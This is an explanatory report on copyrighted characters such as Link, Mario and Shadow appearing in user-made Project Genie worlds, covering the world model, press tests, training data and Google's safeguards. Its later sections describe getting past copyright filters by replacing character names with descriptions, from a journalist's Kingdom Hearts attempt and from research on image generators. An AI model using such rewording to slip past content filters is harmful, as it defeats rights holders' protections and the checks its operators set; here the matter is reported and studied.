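# Copyrighted characters in user-made Project Genie worlds

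## What is Project Genie, and how does a character get into one of its worlds?

Project Genie is an experimental web app from Google that turns a written description or a picture into a small virtual world that the user can walk, drive or fly through for about a minute. Google opened it on 29 January 2026 to adults in the United States who paid for Google AI Ultra, its top AI subscription. Within days, people were posting clips of worlds containing famous game characters. ScreenHub's *Google's Project Genie AI game creation tool is already sparking copyright takedowns* names Sega's Shadow the Hedgehog and Nintendo's Link and Mario.

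In Project Genie, the user describes a character, and several AI models turn that description into a moving figure. A copyrighted character can enter at more than one point in this process.

### A world model in place of a game engine

Project Genie generates its worlds with a world model, an AI model that predicts how a scene will change in response to what someone does in it. At launch it used Genie 3, which Google DeepMind, Google's AI research lab, had announced in August 2025. Shlomi Fruchter, who co-leads the Genie team, explains in Google's *Ask a Techspert* that a world model learns to predict what happens next, given a series of actions, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. His co-lead Jack Parker-Holder credits a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with popularizing the term "world model".

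An ordinary video game, by contrast, runs on a game engine, a program that keeps a full description of the world in memory: a map with coordinates, a 3D model of each object, and code for how high the hero jumps and what happens when he touches a coin. When the player presses a key, the engine updates this description and draws a picture from it. In a Mario game, Mario is a set of files that artists and programmers made.

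Genie 3 starts with a description or an opening image and generates the world frame by frame, 24 times a second. It predicts each new frame from the key the user is pressing and the frames so far. A one-minute visit takes about 1,440 frames. Fruchter says there is "no game engine running in the background". *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) contrasts this method with NeRFs and Gaussian splatting, two other ways of making a walkable scene, which both need an explicit 3D representation of the place.

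If a user turns away from a tree in a game and then turns back, the tree is still there because the map has a tree at that spot. In a Genie world, it is still there only if the model carries it over from earlier frames, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter put this visual memory at about one minute. They also note that small errors accumulate as the model keeps generating, which makes such a world harder to generate than an entire video.

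Nobody writes rules for these worlds. If the user bumps into a ball, it rolls because the model predicts that it will. The worlds have no score or levels to finish. If a score counter appears on screen, it is only part of the image and doesn't keep score.

According to heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, the Genie researchers are thinking primarily of robotics and disaster simulation rather than games. Parker-Holder and Fruchter tested Genie 3 with an AI agent called SIMA, which pursued goals inside the generated worlds by sending the same sort of movement commands that a person would.

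The model redraws a character in a Genie world in every frame, including its walk and jump, and its ability to do so comes from training. There is therefore no character file that Google could find and delete.

### How a user makes a world

The launch announcement, *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026), divides the app into three parts: sketching a world, exploring it and remixing it.

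A user starts sketching a world by describing the environment in one text field and the character in another. 9to5Google's *Google rolling out 'Project Genie' to generate playable worlds* reports that the launch screen displayed the question "What does your world look like?" and also had the user choose a way of getting about, such as walking or flying. McHugh-Johnson (2026), in *Create new worlds in Project Genie with these 4 tips*, suggests that the character can be anything from a tiny blue giraffe to a giant pixelated doll. The user can also specify how it moves, and even that it leaves a puff of smoke with every hop.

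The user can also upload an image and add text to it. McHugh-Johnson advises choosing an image with the character in the centre of the frame and enough background to define the surroundings.

Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, then uses the text or the upload to draw a still preview called the world sketch. The user can add, change or remove parts of the picture and choose between a first-person view, through the character's eyes, and a third-person view, which keeps a character such as Link on the screen.

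Genie 3 takes over only at this point. According to Google's help page for the app, *Get started with Project Genie*, the W, A, S and D keys move the character, the spacebar makes it jump or rise, and the arrow keys turn the camera. At launch the picture was 720p video at roughly 24 frames a second, according to TechSpot, and a bar at the top of the screen counted down 60 seconds.

The 60-second limit was more Google's choice than a constraint of the model, since Parker-Holder and Fruchter had reported a few minutes of continuous interaction with Genie 3. Google chose the limit because of cost, as computing each frame in real time takes a lot of hardware, and short sessions let more people use the model.

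When the time runs out, the user can start again from the same prompts, though the new world may be different. The user can also remix an existing world, including those in Google's gallery, by building on its prompts, or download a video of the visit.

The results were often rough. Rivas and colleagues warned at launch that worlds might stray from the prompt or image, and that characters could be slow to respond or hard to control. Google adds on its help page that a character sometimes runs backwards and that the picture sometimes darkens over the minute. It recommends that users who cannot control the character in a realistic scene try a more game-like version. So a prompt for a famous character does not reliably produce a good copy, and a posted clip may well be the best of several attempts.

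### Where a recognisable character can come in

The most direct way to add a character is through the character field. A user can type a name or describe the figure without naming it, for example as a young swordsman with pointed ears and a green tunic. The environment field also lets a user name a setting from a particular game or fill the place with other characters from that game.

A user can upload an image of a character instead of describing it in words. A screenshot or official artwork shows the exact design, so the models rely much less on what they learned in training. McHugh-Johnson recommends a centred character with plenty of background, and an ordinary screenshot from a third-person adventure game fits that description.

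Nano Banana Pro can also introduce a character. Its preview may resemble a known character more closely than the user's prompt required, and edits can increase the resemblance. Previewing and editing also let a user who wanted something original notice a resemblance and remove it before the world is generated.

When the user walks past the edge of the preview, Genie 3 generates the next stretch of ground and whatever stands on it. In principle, a familiar enemy or building could appear there even if neither the prompt nor the preview contained it. This is probably a minor route compared with typing "Mario", but it means that checking the prompt and the preview cannot catch everything that will appear.

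Someone who remixes a world builds on another person's prompts, and can end up with the same character without having thought of it or uploaded anything.

A world lasts one minute inside the app, and the same prompts may never produce quite the same world again. Users can download a video of their world, which gives them a fixed copy they can post anywhere.

Kotaku reported on launch day that Jay Peters, a journalist at The Verge who had early access from Google, had already made several playable imitations of Nintendo games. One was a version of *The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild* with a working paraglider.

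### Who could use it, and what Genie 4 changed

Project Genie was open only to Google AI Ultra subscribers aged 18 or over in the United States, excluding those on the business version of the plan. The subscription cost $250 a month, or about half that under an introductory three-month deal. These limits must have kept the first group of users fairly small, though their clips could reach anyone.

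In May 2026 Google extended the app to Ultra subscribers in other countries. At its I/O developer conference that month, it also announced worlds based on real places, using Street View photographs, heise online reported. The places had to be in the United States, at least as of late October.

Google DeepMind announced the next model, Genie 4, on 27 October. Selected testers had it first, according to Slashdot's *Google's Genie 4 World Model Adds Audio, More Realistic Worlds* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch's report. On 18 November, Rivas and Kumar (2026) announced in *Genie 4 is now available* that Ultra subscribers could use it in Project Genie. Subscribers to the cheaper Google AI Pro plan could join a waiting list, according to Google's announcement as quoted in らぼまる's *Genie 4、Google AI Ultra対象ユーザーに提供開始* (2026), a Japanese news report. Genie 3 remained available, with its own upgrades.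 The update also added a community gallery and an AI agent that helps users build their worlds.

Users can now type instructions while they explore, which is the most important change for characters. Genie 3 could already do this in Google's 2025 demonstrations, where a line of text would change the weather or bring in a new character, but Rivas and colleagues said at launch that Project Genie did not yet include it. In January, therefore, users could add their own text and images only before the world began. With Genie 4, a user can start in an empty meadow and ask for a blue hedgehog half a minute later. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move like real life* that users can add people and objects this way while the model keeps the rest of the scene consistent.

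Genie 4 also generates sound, which no earlier real-time world model from Google did. It produces background noise to suit the scene, and characters can talk to each other and react aloud to what happens around them. A world could therefore also imitate a well-known character's voice. Gangwar adds that everything Genie 4 makes carries SynthID, an invisible watermark that identifies AI output. The watermark can help show where a clip came from, but it doesn't stop a character from appearing in a world.

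The current length of a visit is less clear. Gangwar and the TechCrunch report both say that Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double the limit of Genie 3. But that figure describes the model, and Google has set a shorter limit in the app before. The help page still gave 60 seconds on 23 October, almost four weeks before Genie 4 reached Project Genie. Two minutes is only a reasonable guess for the present limit.

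### Copyright in a character, and takedown notices

Copyright gives the maker of an original work, or whoever has bought the rights, control over copying it, adapting it and showing it to the public. A new work based on an older one is a derivative work, and normally only the copyright owner may authorise it. Copyright doesn't cover ideas, so anyone may make a game about a plumber who rescues a princess.

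A character can fall on either side of that line. Nobody owns a stock figure such as a knight or a grumpy wizard. But if a character is distinctive enough, courts in the United States treat it as protected by copyright in its own right, apart from the game or film it first appeared in. A new picture of Mario can therefore infringe Nintendo's copyright even if it shows him in a pose and a place that Nintendo never drew. Whether a particular picture does so depends on further tests, and on defences such as fair use. The name "Mario" alone falls under trademark law, which protects names and logos that identify a product's maker.

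A takedown notice is a rights holder's request that a website remove a copy of their work. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 sets the procedure. The rights holder identifies the work and the copy, and states a good-faith belief that nobody authorised the use. A website that removes the copy promptly can keep its legal protection against claims over what its users upload. The person who posted the copy can object with a counter-notice.

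No judge reviews the notice before the clip is removed. Removal therefore shows that somebody complained, but not that the clip broke the law, and a clip that stays up may not have been noticed. The notice goes to the site hosting the video, which can remove that copy, but the person who made it can go back to Project Genie and make another.

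## What did early users make, and how good is the evidence?

The best evidence of copyrighted characters in early Project Genie worlds comes from one journalist, Jay Peters of The Verge, who published three imitations of Nintendo games on launch day. Other users soon posted clips of their own, including some with Sega's Shadow the Hedgehog. By 2 February at least eight more outlets had written about these worlds, but they mostly described Peters's videos, users' posts or each other's articles. The app could certainly produce such worlds in its first days, but it is much harder to tell how often it did.

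### The three Nintendo imitations

In The Verge's *Google’s AI helped me make bad Nintendo knockoffs*, Peters describes trying some of Google's ready-made worlds, then having a lot more fun making worlds with recognisable characters.

One world imitated *Super Mario 64*, a 1996 game in which Mario runs and jumps through cartoonish 3D landscapes. Peters could walk and jump in his version, but he writes little else about it and relies on a video to show the rest. Shortly before he published, the app stopped letting him make worlds of this kind.

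Another world imitated *Metroid Prime*, a series of science-fiction shooting games. Peters says only that *Metroid Prime 4: Beyond*, which he hadn't liked, was better than his version. To Kotaku's reporter, it looked like an odd mixture of the third and fourth games. Neither describes Samus Aran, the armoured bounty hunter players control in the series, so this is the least detailed of the three accounts.

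The imitation of *The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild* got the most attention. In the original 2017 game, Link explores a large fantasy kingdom called Hyrule and can glide down from high places. In *Google AI Project Genie Allows You to Create Playable Worlds From Prompts*, an IGN article, Phillips (2026) describes a knock-off Link who runs around a place similar to Hyrule, leaps off a cliff and opens a glider. Creative Bloq's *Can Google's Project Genie really 'make Mario and Zelda games'* (2026) found the imitation of the game's visual style fairly convincing. The imitation also had faults, such as briefly showing Peters two Links on the screen.

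This is good evidence that Project Genie made these particular worlds. Peters made the worlds himself, showed them under his own name and asked Google why the app had allowed Nintendo's characters. Diego Rivas, a product manager at Google DeepMind, answered that the tool follows users' prompts. He did not dispute that it had made the worlds.

Peters doesn't give his prompts for those worlds, though. The only prompt he prints is for *Kingdom Hearts*, a game series that mixes Disney characters with others, and the app refused to generate that world. Readers can't tell whether he typed "Link", described the character or uploaded a picture, or how many attempts each world took.

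### Who used the app, and who retold the story

A second hands-on report, published the same day, had nearly the opposite result. In *I built marshmallow castles in Google's new AI world generator*, a TechCrunch article, Bellan (2026) could not generate anything that resembled Disney's work or other copyrighted material. She doesn't list what she tried, so she may never have asked for Mario. If she mostly tried Disney characters, the two tests agree, because Peters's *Kingdom Hearts* prompt was also full of Disney characters. Her successful worlds included a marshmallow castle with a chocolate river, and a stuffed toy that explored her desk.

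Most other reporters retold Peters's story, and the five articles described here add no tests of their own. Kotaku covered it on launch day, as did Whitwam (2026), in *Google Project Genie lets you create interactive worlds*, at Ars Technica. Nintendo Life's *Google's 'Project Genie' Is Basically A Massive Plagiarism Tool* (2026) followed on 30 January, drawing on Kotaku and quoting Peters at length. PC Gamer's *Google's new AI 'world model' has seemingly spooked videogame investors* added a joke from the game developer Rami Ismail about copying in Nintendo's lawyers, but took its examples of worlds from The Verge. Phillips also relied on The Verge, along with footage from social media.

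Video Games Chronicle (VGC) looked at what other users were posting. Its article *Google rolls out prototype of Project Genie* says that "some" of the videos included copyrighted characters, though the subheading says "often". The text names no character. On 30 January, GamesIndustry.biz's *Google releases Project Genie AI tool for creating "playable worlds"* credited VGC with two examples, Shadow the Hedgehog and *Breath of the Wild*, which presumably came from posts that VGC had embedded. Neither outlet reported testing the tool itself, and GamesIndustry.biz described the clips as "apparently generated" by Project Genie.

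Later reports got some details wrong. Phillips counts *Kingdom Hearts* among the playable scenes that Peters made, but Peters got only a still preview before the app blocked him. Hitmarker, a games jobs site, lists *Kingdom Hearts* among the franchises in videos that users had shared. Another user may have made such a video, but nobody describes one, and the listing more likely comes from a misreading of Peters's failed attempt. ScreenHub reported on 2 February that the app appeared to have no specific safeguards against the use of copyrighted material, although Peters and Bellan had both described refusals four days earlier.

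### Shadow the Hedgehog and other users' clips

Among characters from outside Nintendo, the evidence is strongest for Shadow, the black-furred rival of Sega's Sonic. Both GamesIndustry.biz and ScreenHub name him, but neither says who made the clips, what the prompt was or what Shadow does in them, and ScreenHub may have taken the example from the earlier reports. There is little reason to doubt that the clips existed, since a Shadow world should be no harder to make than a Mario world. But nobody has described one in enough detail for a reader to judge how much the character looks like Shadow.

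ScreenHub also mentions clips with Link and Mario, some of which copyright holders were already removing. The only clip it describes in any detail shows a scene from *Breath of the Wild*, with familiar surroundings and gliding. That sounds like Peters's video, so it probably isn't a second Zelda world.

Other users tried *Grand Theft Auto*, Rockstar's crime game series. Creative Bloq embeds two posts about *GTA VI*, which Rockstar had not yet released. One presents a clip as a "greenland version" of the game. The other includes the user's prompt, which asks for a game "better than GTA VI, made by Leslie Benzies", a former producer of the series. This prompt names no character from the games, and Phillips says only that one such world had "similarities" to them. The clips may imitate a familiar kind of game more than any particular character.

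In *Google DeepMind Launches Project Genie For AI-Generated Worlds, Try It Here*, an article for the technology site HotHardware, Harper also mentions in passing that Project Genie can, when copyright issues don't get in the way, generate a playable facsimile of *Elden Ring*, a dark fantasy game from the Japanese studio FromSoftware. He doesn't say who made one or where he saw it. He may well have had a real clip in mind, but this is the weakest of the named examples and shows very little on its own.

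Almost all of these worlds imitate games. The only example connected to film is a "1st person Harry Potter world", which a user posted on 30 January and Creative Bloq embedded. Harry may not appear in a first-person view, and the clip could resemble the Harry Potter games as easily as the films. Peters's *Kingdom Hearts* preview contained close likenesses of Donald Duck, Goofy and Jack Skellington, the hero of the film *The Nightmare Before Christmas*, but it never became a world.

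The shortage of film characters doesn't prove that Genie 3 was worse at them. Many of the reporters wrote for games sites, and their readers would care more about Link than about Darth Vader. Both testers also ran into refusals over Disney, which owns a large share of the best-known film characters.

The dates on the embedded posts are approximate. Creative Bloq's copy of Peters's post about Link is dated 31 January, but Nintendo Life quoted the same post a day earlier.

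### Were the worlds playable?

The worlds were "playable", as headlines called them, only in a narrow sense. In the Nintendo imitations, the player could move the character, make it jump and turn the camera, but there were no goals, scores or sound. In Peters's version of *Super Mario 64*, the player could only walk or jump around, whereas in the real game the player hunts for stars that open up new levels.

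Even walking was difficult. Peters noticed a delay between pressing a key and seeing the result, and it was worse than the lag he sometimes gets with cloud gaming, where a distant server runs the game. He suspected his office Wi-Fi, but the delay persisted when he moved closer to the router, and he judged the worlds "basically unplayable". Occasionally he could turn the camera but couldn't move the character.

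Bellan, who says she isn't a gamer, had similar trouble in her own worlds. Keys often did nothing or sent her the wrong way, and several times her characters walked through walls or other solid objects. Bad Wi-Fi in one office can't explain both reporters' problems, and Google had warned users about poor control.

The paraglider in the Zelda world was the most game-like feature in any of the clips, but the player didn't really control it. Kotaku called it usable and listed gliding among the things a user could do. Harper points out that in the original game, the player has to press a button to open the paraglider. In the imitation, it opened automatically when Link jumped off a cliff, which surprised Peters.

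The surroundings could also change during a visit. In one of Google's ready-made worlds, the user rolls a ball that leaves a trail of paint on the snow, and Peters found that parts of the trail sometimes disappeared. In another, a stretch of racetrack turned into grass. But when Bellan turned back to places she had already seen, they mostly stayed the same, although a second mug appeared on one desk. The second Link may have been a similar error.

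Peters (2026) was critical again in February. In *AI can't make good video game worlds yet*, he called the physics sloppy and the environments rudimentary, and rated his Nintendo imitations far below anything Nintendo makes by hand. He also pointed out that users couldn't load a world into a game engine, where a developer might have added the missing rules and levels.

The same article quotes Karl Slatoff, president of Rockstar's parent company Take-Two, who told investors that the technology looked more like "procedurally generated interactive video at this point". Slatoff had an obvious interest in playing down a possible competitor, since Take-Two's share price had just fallen. Still, his description fits what Peters and Bellan experienced better than the word "game" does.

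The reviewer at Fast Company Middle East found that Google's own demonstrations also lacked rules and goals, so a careless prompt wasn't the reason the Mario world was empty. The reviewer also thought movement at 24 frames a second was too choppy for a modern game, which can reach 120 on a powerful computer.

Creative Bloq distinguishes a "movable" character from a "playable" one, and by that distinction Link and Mario were movable but not playable. The clips can easily hide the difference, because viewers see smooth footage without feeling the delay or knowing which keys the user pressed. Kotaku even had to tell its readers that Peters's videos showed something interactive. A world that is no fun to play can still contain a very good likeness of Link, and the clips are much better evidence of how the characters looked than of how they played.

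### How common were such worlds?

Nobody seems to have counted how many of the early worlds contained copyrighted characters, and Google has not published even the total number of worlds that users made in those first days. ScreenHub wrote that "many" of the clips featured established characters and VGC wrote "some", but neither describes taking a sample.

Social media would give a skewed sample anyway. A clip of Link usually attracts more attention than a clip of a squirrel the user invented, and a user whose prompt the app refused has no video to post. The same video can also appear in many places, as Peters's did, and be counted more than once. But some users probably made a Mario world for their own amusement and never posted it, so counting clips could overstate or understate the number of such worlds.

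None of the outlets reports checking whether users' clips came from Project Genie or from an ordinary AI video generator. The evidence is usually the user's own caption. Most of the captions are probably honest, since the app was new and people wanted to show it off, but Peters's three worlds are the only ones that a named reporter vouches for from his own use of the app.

One good test is enough to show that something is possible, so these gaps don't undermine the basic finding. But because of them, we can't say what share of early worlds contained copyrighted characters, or which company's characters users copied most. Nintendo dominates the coverage partly because Peters chose three Nintendo games.

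### Tests after the May and November updates

The worldwide release in May 2026 let many more people repeat Peters's test. The app had changed little in the ways that bothered him. Engadget's *Project Genie adds Google Street View integration* reports the same time limit, resolution and frame rate as in January.

The people who published tests were more interested in the new Street View feature. The Decoder's *Google pairs its Genie world model with Street View* (2026) describes worlds that a user, Bilawal Sidhu, posted on 19 May. He drove a Formula 1 car with Google Maps branding down the Las Vegas Strip, rode past the Palace of Fine Arts as a squirrel on a scooter, steered a boat across a lake in Austin and walked through the White House. The worlds still had soft textures, unstable geometry and surreal transitions. None of them involved a well-known character, so they don't show whether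 the app would still produce Link.

The November update addressed some of the complaints from January. Worlds made with Genie 4 can now have sound. AlternativeTo's *Google opens Project Genie with Genie 4 for AI Ultra users* (2026) reports that users of the older Genie 3 can now explore a world for three minutes, up from one, and trigger events as they go. A clip from either model could now show much more of a character than the January clips did.

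As of early December, however, no reporter appears to have published a test like Peters's with Genie 4 or the upgraded Genie 3, and no outlet has described a user's clip of Mario, Link or Shadow from either version. Genie 4 had been open to subscribers for less than three weeks, and the novelty that drew reporters to the first Nintendo imitations had worn off. The lack of new examples could mean that Google now blocks these characters more effectively, or just that nobody has written about any new clips.

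## Why could the model reproduce characters and the way they move?

The most likely reason is that Google's models learned from many pictures and videos of these characters, but Google hasn't confirmed this for any particular game. A good likeness doesn't always prove that the world model learned from them, because the likeness may come from the image model that draws the preview or from a picture the user uploaded. The best clue about the world model itself is a movement, the paragliding in Jay Peters's imitation of *Breath of the Wild*.

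### The paraglider

In The Verge, Peters offers a partial explanation for why the paraglider opened by itself when his Link jumped off a cliff. He reasons that there must be many videos of *Breath of the Wild* players jumping and then gliding forward, and that the model "probably learned from" those. This is his inference, and Google has not confirmed that Genie 3 was trained on footage of the game.

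The inference fits the way such a model works. At each step, roughly speaking, Genie 3 estimates

P(next frame | frames so far, key pressed, description),

which is the probability of each possible next frame, given everything that came before. Training adjusts the model until it gives a high probability to the frames that really did come next in the videos.

Suppose the training videos include 1,000 clips of Link leaping off a high cliff, and he opens the glider in 900 of them. When a user's Link leaps off a similar cliff, the frames so far look like those clips, so a glider is the most likely thing to appear above him. Once it appears in one frame, the model uses that frame, along with the earlier ones, to predict the next. In the clips, an open glider usually stays open until Link lands, so the model can produce the whole glide, from opening to landing, without a rule about gliders.

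A video also doesn't show which buttons the player presses. In the real game, the player presses a button to open the glider, but a recording shows only Link falling and then gliding. A model that learned from recordings alone could easily treat the glide as something that follows a jump, and Project Genie has no key for opening a glider.

Game footage is probably very good material for learning how a character moves, because a game plays the same stored animations for every player, often from a camera behind the hero. Thousands of people who record themselves playing as Link therefore record the same few movements, whereas an actor never runs exactly the same way twice.

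There are other possible explanations for the glider. *Fortnite* and *Genshin Impact* also let players glide, so Genie 3 may have learned a more general pattern in which adventurers glide after leaping from high places. The glider could also have come from the prompt, which Peters hasn't published for this world. Rivas and colleagues list Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, among the models behind the app but don't explain what it does there. If Gemini expands short prompts into longer ones, it might have added a paraglider.

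Both explanations are guesses, and Peters's is simpler. Someone could test it by putting an original character on the same cliff with a prompt that doesn't mention gliding. If that character glides too, the movement has little to do with Link.

### What Google has said about the training data

Google has said very little about how it trained Genie 3. Diego Rivas, the product manager who answered Peters's questions, said that the model was "trained primarily on publicly available data from the web". Anyone can look at publicly available material, but it can still be copyrighted, and its owner may not have agreed to its use. A trailer on Nintendo's website is publicly available, and so is a fan's recording of the whole game. The word "primarily" allows for other data, which Rivas didn't describe. His statement is compatible with Peters's inference, but it includes no mention of video or of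 any specific game or website.

In Google's announcements, Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe what Genie 3 can do but not what it was trained on, and Rivas and colleagues don't mention its training data in the launch post either.

Google publishes model cards for many of its models. These short documents describe how it built and tested them. On 23 November 2026, when Genie 4 had been in Project Genie for five days, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* included cards for the video generator Veo 3, music generators and several robotics models, but none for any version of Genie. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, the model's web page, covers its limitations and safety testing but not its training data.

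More is known about the first Genie, which Google DeepMind introduced in early 2024. The researchers trained it on videos of 2D platform games, the kind that first made Mario famous. The encyclopedia article *Genie (world model)* puts the amount at thousands of hours, and an Ars Technica headline from March 2024, cited in *Genie (AI model)*, puts it at 30,000 hours.

These videos came with no record of which buttons the players had pressed, so the researchers had the system compare successive frames and work out a small set of actions that could account for the changes, such as a step to the right or a jump. A user could then steer a new world with those actions. Google DeepMind could therefore use ordinary gameplay videos to train a model that makes controllable worlds more than a year before Genie 3 came out. But Genie 3 makes realistic 3D worlds, and Google may have changed both the data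 and the method in between.

Other developers of world models have also used games. *Infinite-World* (2026), a paper that compares a new world model with existing ones, describes one of them, Hunyuan-GameCraft, as optimised on footage from big-budget games. Another, Matrix-Game 2.0, was trained on synthetic data made with *Grand Theft Auto V* and the game engine Unreal Engine 5. Game footage would have been a normal choice for Google too, but this doesn't show whether Google used it.

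Nano Banana Pro, which draws the preview, has more documentation. Its technical name is Gemini 3 Pro Image, and it belongs to the Gemini 3 Pro family. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes the list of training sources in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). Those sources include material that Google's crawlers collected from websites, commercially licensed data, data from users of Google's products and AI-generated synthetic data.

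Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which follows a European Union template, adds that the initial training data for the family included images and video. The template calls for the most relevant domain names that the company crawled. Google answered with "publicly available websites across educational, government, legal, and research sectors", which gives no indication that the model can draw Donald Duck.

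The same document describes Google-Extended, a control that lets website owners decide whether Google may use content crawled from their sites to train certain Gemini models. This wouldn't help Nintendo much with Link, because Nintendo can set the control only on its own websites, and pictures of Link also appear on fan sites, in online shops and in game reviews.

### Did Google train Genie on YouTube videos?

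Nintendo Life states as fact that Google trained Project Genie on billions of hours of YouTube footage, mostly without permission, but gives no source. The claim may well be based on what Google has admitted about other models.

CNBC (2025) reported in June that Google was using YouTube's catalogue of 20 billion videos to train AI models, including Gemini and Veo 3. Google confirmed that it trains AI models on YouTube videos, but said it uses only a subset of them and honours specific agreements with creators and media companies. Creators can't opt out of this training, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Videos Are Being Used to Train Google’s AI ‘Responsibly’*.

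These reports appeared about two months before Google announced Genie 3, so they don't show whether it was trained on YouTube videos. But there is fairly good indirect evidence that the Genie team used at least some. Google owns an enormous collection of gameplay videos and had already used YouTube to train Veo 3, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter present Veo and Genie as parts of the same effort to simulate the world.

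The figure of "billions of hours" is much harder to believe, because Google says it uses only a subset of the videos for its other models. Google hasn't disclosed which videos are in that subset, so it's unknown whether they include recordings of *Breath of the Wild*.

"Without permission" is also ambiguous, because it could mean the uploader's permission or Nintendo's. Someone who uploads a recording of *Breath of the Wild* has accepted YouTube's terms but doesn't own Link, so Google could have the uploader's agreement without Nintendo's. Google could also have an unannounced agreement with Nintendo, although nothing suggests that it does. Whether Google needed Nintendo's permission at all is a legal question that doesn't depend on how well the model draws Link.

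### The preview, the upload and the world model

A clip of Link from Project Genie doesn't by itself show that Genie 3 had learned what Link looks like, because Genie 3 starts from a finished picture and makes it move. If the user typed only text, the image model Nano Banana Pro drew that picture, so it must have learned Link's appearance. If the user uploaded a screenshot, even Nano Banana Pro may not have needed to.

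Google's models have worked from supplied pictures for some time. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced Genie 2, the predecessor of Genie 3, as a model that could make a playable world from a single image. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) reports using Veo to generate eight-second videos from a text instruction and a picture that served as the first frame. One of Google's sample prompts for Genie 4 asks the model to turn an illustrated city street into a place the user can explore, in exactly the style of the illustration. Presumably a user could do much the same with a drawing of a character nobody else had seen.

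Researchers can supply a first frame to see what a world model adds by itself. In examples from *WorldRoamBench* (2026), a test of how stable such worlds remain, pairs of models received the same first frame and the same series of key presses. One frame showed a figure in a narrow corridor. Happy Oyster kept the figure between the walls, while Genie 3 generated a walk through a wall into the vegetation.

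For Link too, the useful evidence is any detail that could not have come from the first frame. In third-person view the camera often starts behind the character, so the preview may show only his back. If the user turns the camera around and Link has the right face, the model probably learned that face in training, unless the prompt described it.

A still picture doesn't contain movement either, so a distinctive movement is also good evidence. An ordinary walk or jump isn't, because the model could give those to any human figure. Peters mentions nothing else that his Mario could do, which makes the paraglider much more important as evidence.

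Even when a user uploads a picture of a character, Genie 3 may also use what it learned in training. The picture may resemble the training videos closely enough for the model to continue it as those videos would continue. For example, if a user uploads a screenshot of Link that shows his clothes and hair, the model might add his paraglider from what it learned.

In Genie 4, the source of a character's likeness is easier to identify when the user adds the character mid-visit, because that character has no preview. If a user types "Sonic" and a convincing Sonic runs in, the likeness must come from something the models learned.

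It would be harder to say which model had learned a character. Google DeepMind writes that Gemini Omni, a model that also generates and edits video, "anchors simulations in real-world appearance and behavior" for Genie 4, while other Gemini models interpret prompts and plan events. It doesn't explain what anchoring involves. If Genie 4 gets the appearance of things from Gemini Omni, an accurate Sonic could result as much from Omni's training as from Genie's.

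A character's likeness may also weaken during a visit. Google DeepMind warns that visual details can drift, especially in longer visits or after several complex edits. It says continuous interaction with Genie 4 lasts around a minute.

### Drawing a character without its name

Peters's failed attempt at *Kingdom Hearts* is the best evidence about the image model. His first prompt named Donald, Goofy, Jack Skellington and Cloud Strife, a swordsman from the *Final Fantasy* games. It described Sora, the hero of the series, without naming him, as a spiky-haired anime teenager with a blade like a key. The app refused to make this world. Peters then replaced the names with descriptions, and the preview showed what he called "dead ringers" for all five characters.

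The preview never became a world, so this attempt provides no evidence about Genie 3. It does show that Nano Banana Pro can produce a particular copyrighted character from a description, though Peters wrote his descriptions with those characters in mind and may have made them very precise.

Researchers had measured the same effect in older models. In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested five image generators and one video generator on 50 popular characters, including Mario, Link, Pikachu, Batman and Elsa. They did most of the work on the image generator Playground v2.5. They used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that interprets images, to judge whether each result was recognisable as the character. Its judgments were 82.5% accurate, so the counts are approximate.

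Playground v2.5 produced about 60% of the characters when the prompt was just the character's name. It still produced about 48% when the prompt was a description of around 60 words that left out the name.

Much shorter prompts worked too. The words "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario. To find such prompts for other characters, He and colleagues looked for the words that appeared most often with each character's name in LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images. Five of these words worked almost as well as a full description, and twenty worked better.

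This suggests that the captions are a large part of the explanation. An image generator learns to connect words with pictures. If most of the training pictures captioned with "videogame" and "plumber" show Mario, the model learns that a video game plumber looks like Mario, and a user who asks for the general type gets Nintendo's design.

The wording of a description also mattered. Luxi He and colleagues made 100 descriptions of each character and ranked each description by how closely its numerical representation in the model matched that of the character's name. The top-ranked descriptions produced 24 of the 50 characters, and the bottom-ranked ones produced 16. When a prompt used the character's name, a small spelling mistake usually stopped the character from appearing.

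The video generator, VideoFusion, gave similar results. It produced about 28 of the 50 characters from their names, and it also produced characters from keywords that didn't include names. Its videos also contained watermarks, presumably learned from watermarked footage in its training data. DALL·E 3, a commercial image generator from OpenAI, refused prompts with characters' names but still drew some of the characters from descriptions.

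VideoFusion makes video directly from text, whereas Project Genie generates an image first and then animates it. He et al. expected their findings on image generators to apply to video systems that start from a generated image. The findings should also apply to Project Genie's preview, though they didn't test Nano Banana Pro, the much newer model that generates it.

Image generators sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly, which researchers call memorisation, but the models in this study were doing something different. He and colleagues compare a character to a general concept, because it can appear in many poses, sizes and variations. A model that has learned Mario this way can draw him in a pose that appears in none of its training pictures. A search for copied images would miss that drawing, even if anyone who saw it would recognise Mario at once.

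A world model needs the same ability in order to keep Link recognisable while a user walks him around and turns the camera. But He and colleagues scored whether a character was recognisable, not whether it moved like the original, so their results help explain how the model could reproduce Link's hair and tunic much more than how it could reproduce his glide.

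## What did Google's safeguards block, and what did they let through?

Project Genie blocked some copyrighted characters when it opened, but it seems to have blocked Disney's much more reliably than Nintendo's. Jay Peters made three Nintendo worlds but couldn't make one based on *Kingdom Hearts*, and by the time he published his article, the app was also refusing *Super Mario 64*. Google hasn't explained how it chooses which characters to block. The evidence comes mostly from Peters's few attempts and from other people's tests of Google's image tools about two weeks later.

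### The Verge's test, attempt by attempt

Peters was playing with the app rather than running an experiment, but the attempts he describes in The Verge amount to a small one.

| What Peters asked for | Preview | World |
|---|---|---|
| *Kingdom Hearts*, with characters' names | None mentioned | Refused |
| *Kingdom Hearts*, with descriptions instead of names | Close likenesses of five characters | Refused |
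| *Breath of the Wild* and *Metroid Prime* imitations | Not described | Generated |
| *Super Mario 64* imitation, at first | Not described | Generated |
| *Super Mario 64* imitation, shortly before publication | Not described | Refused |

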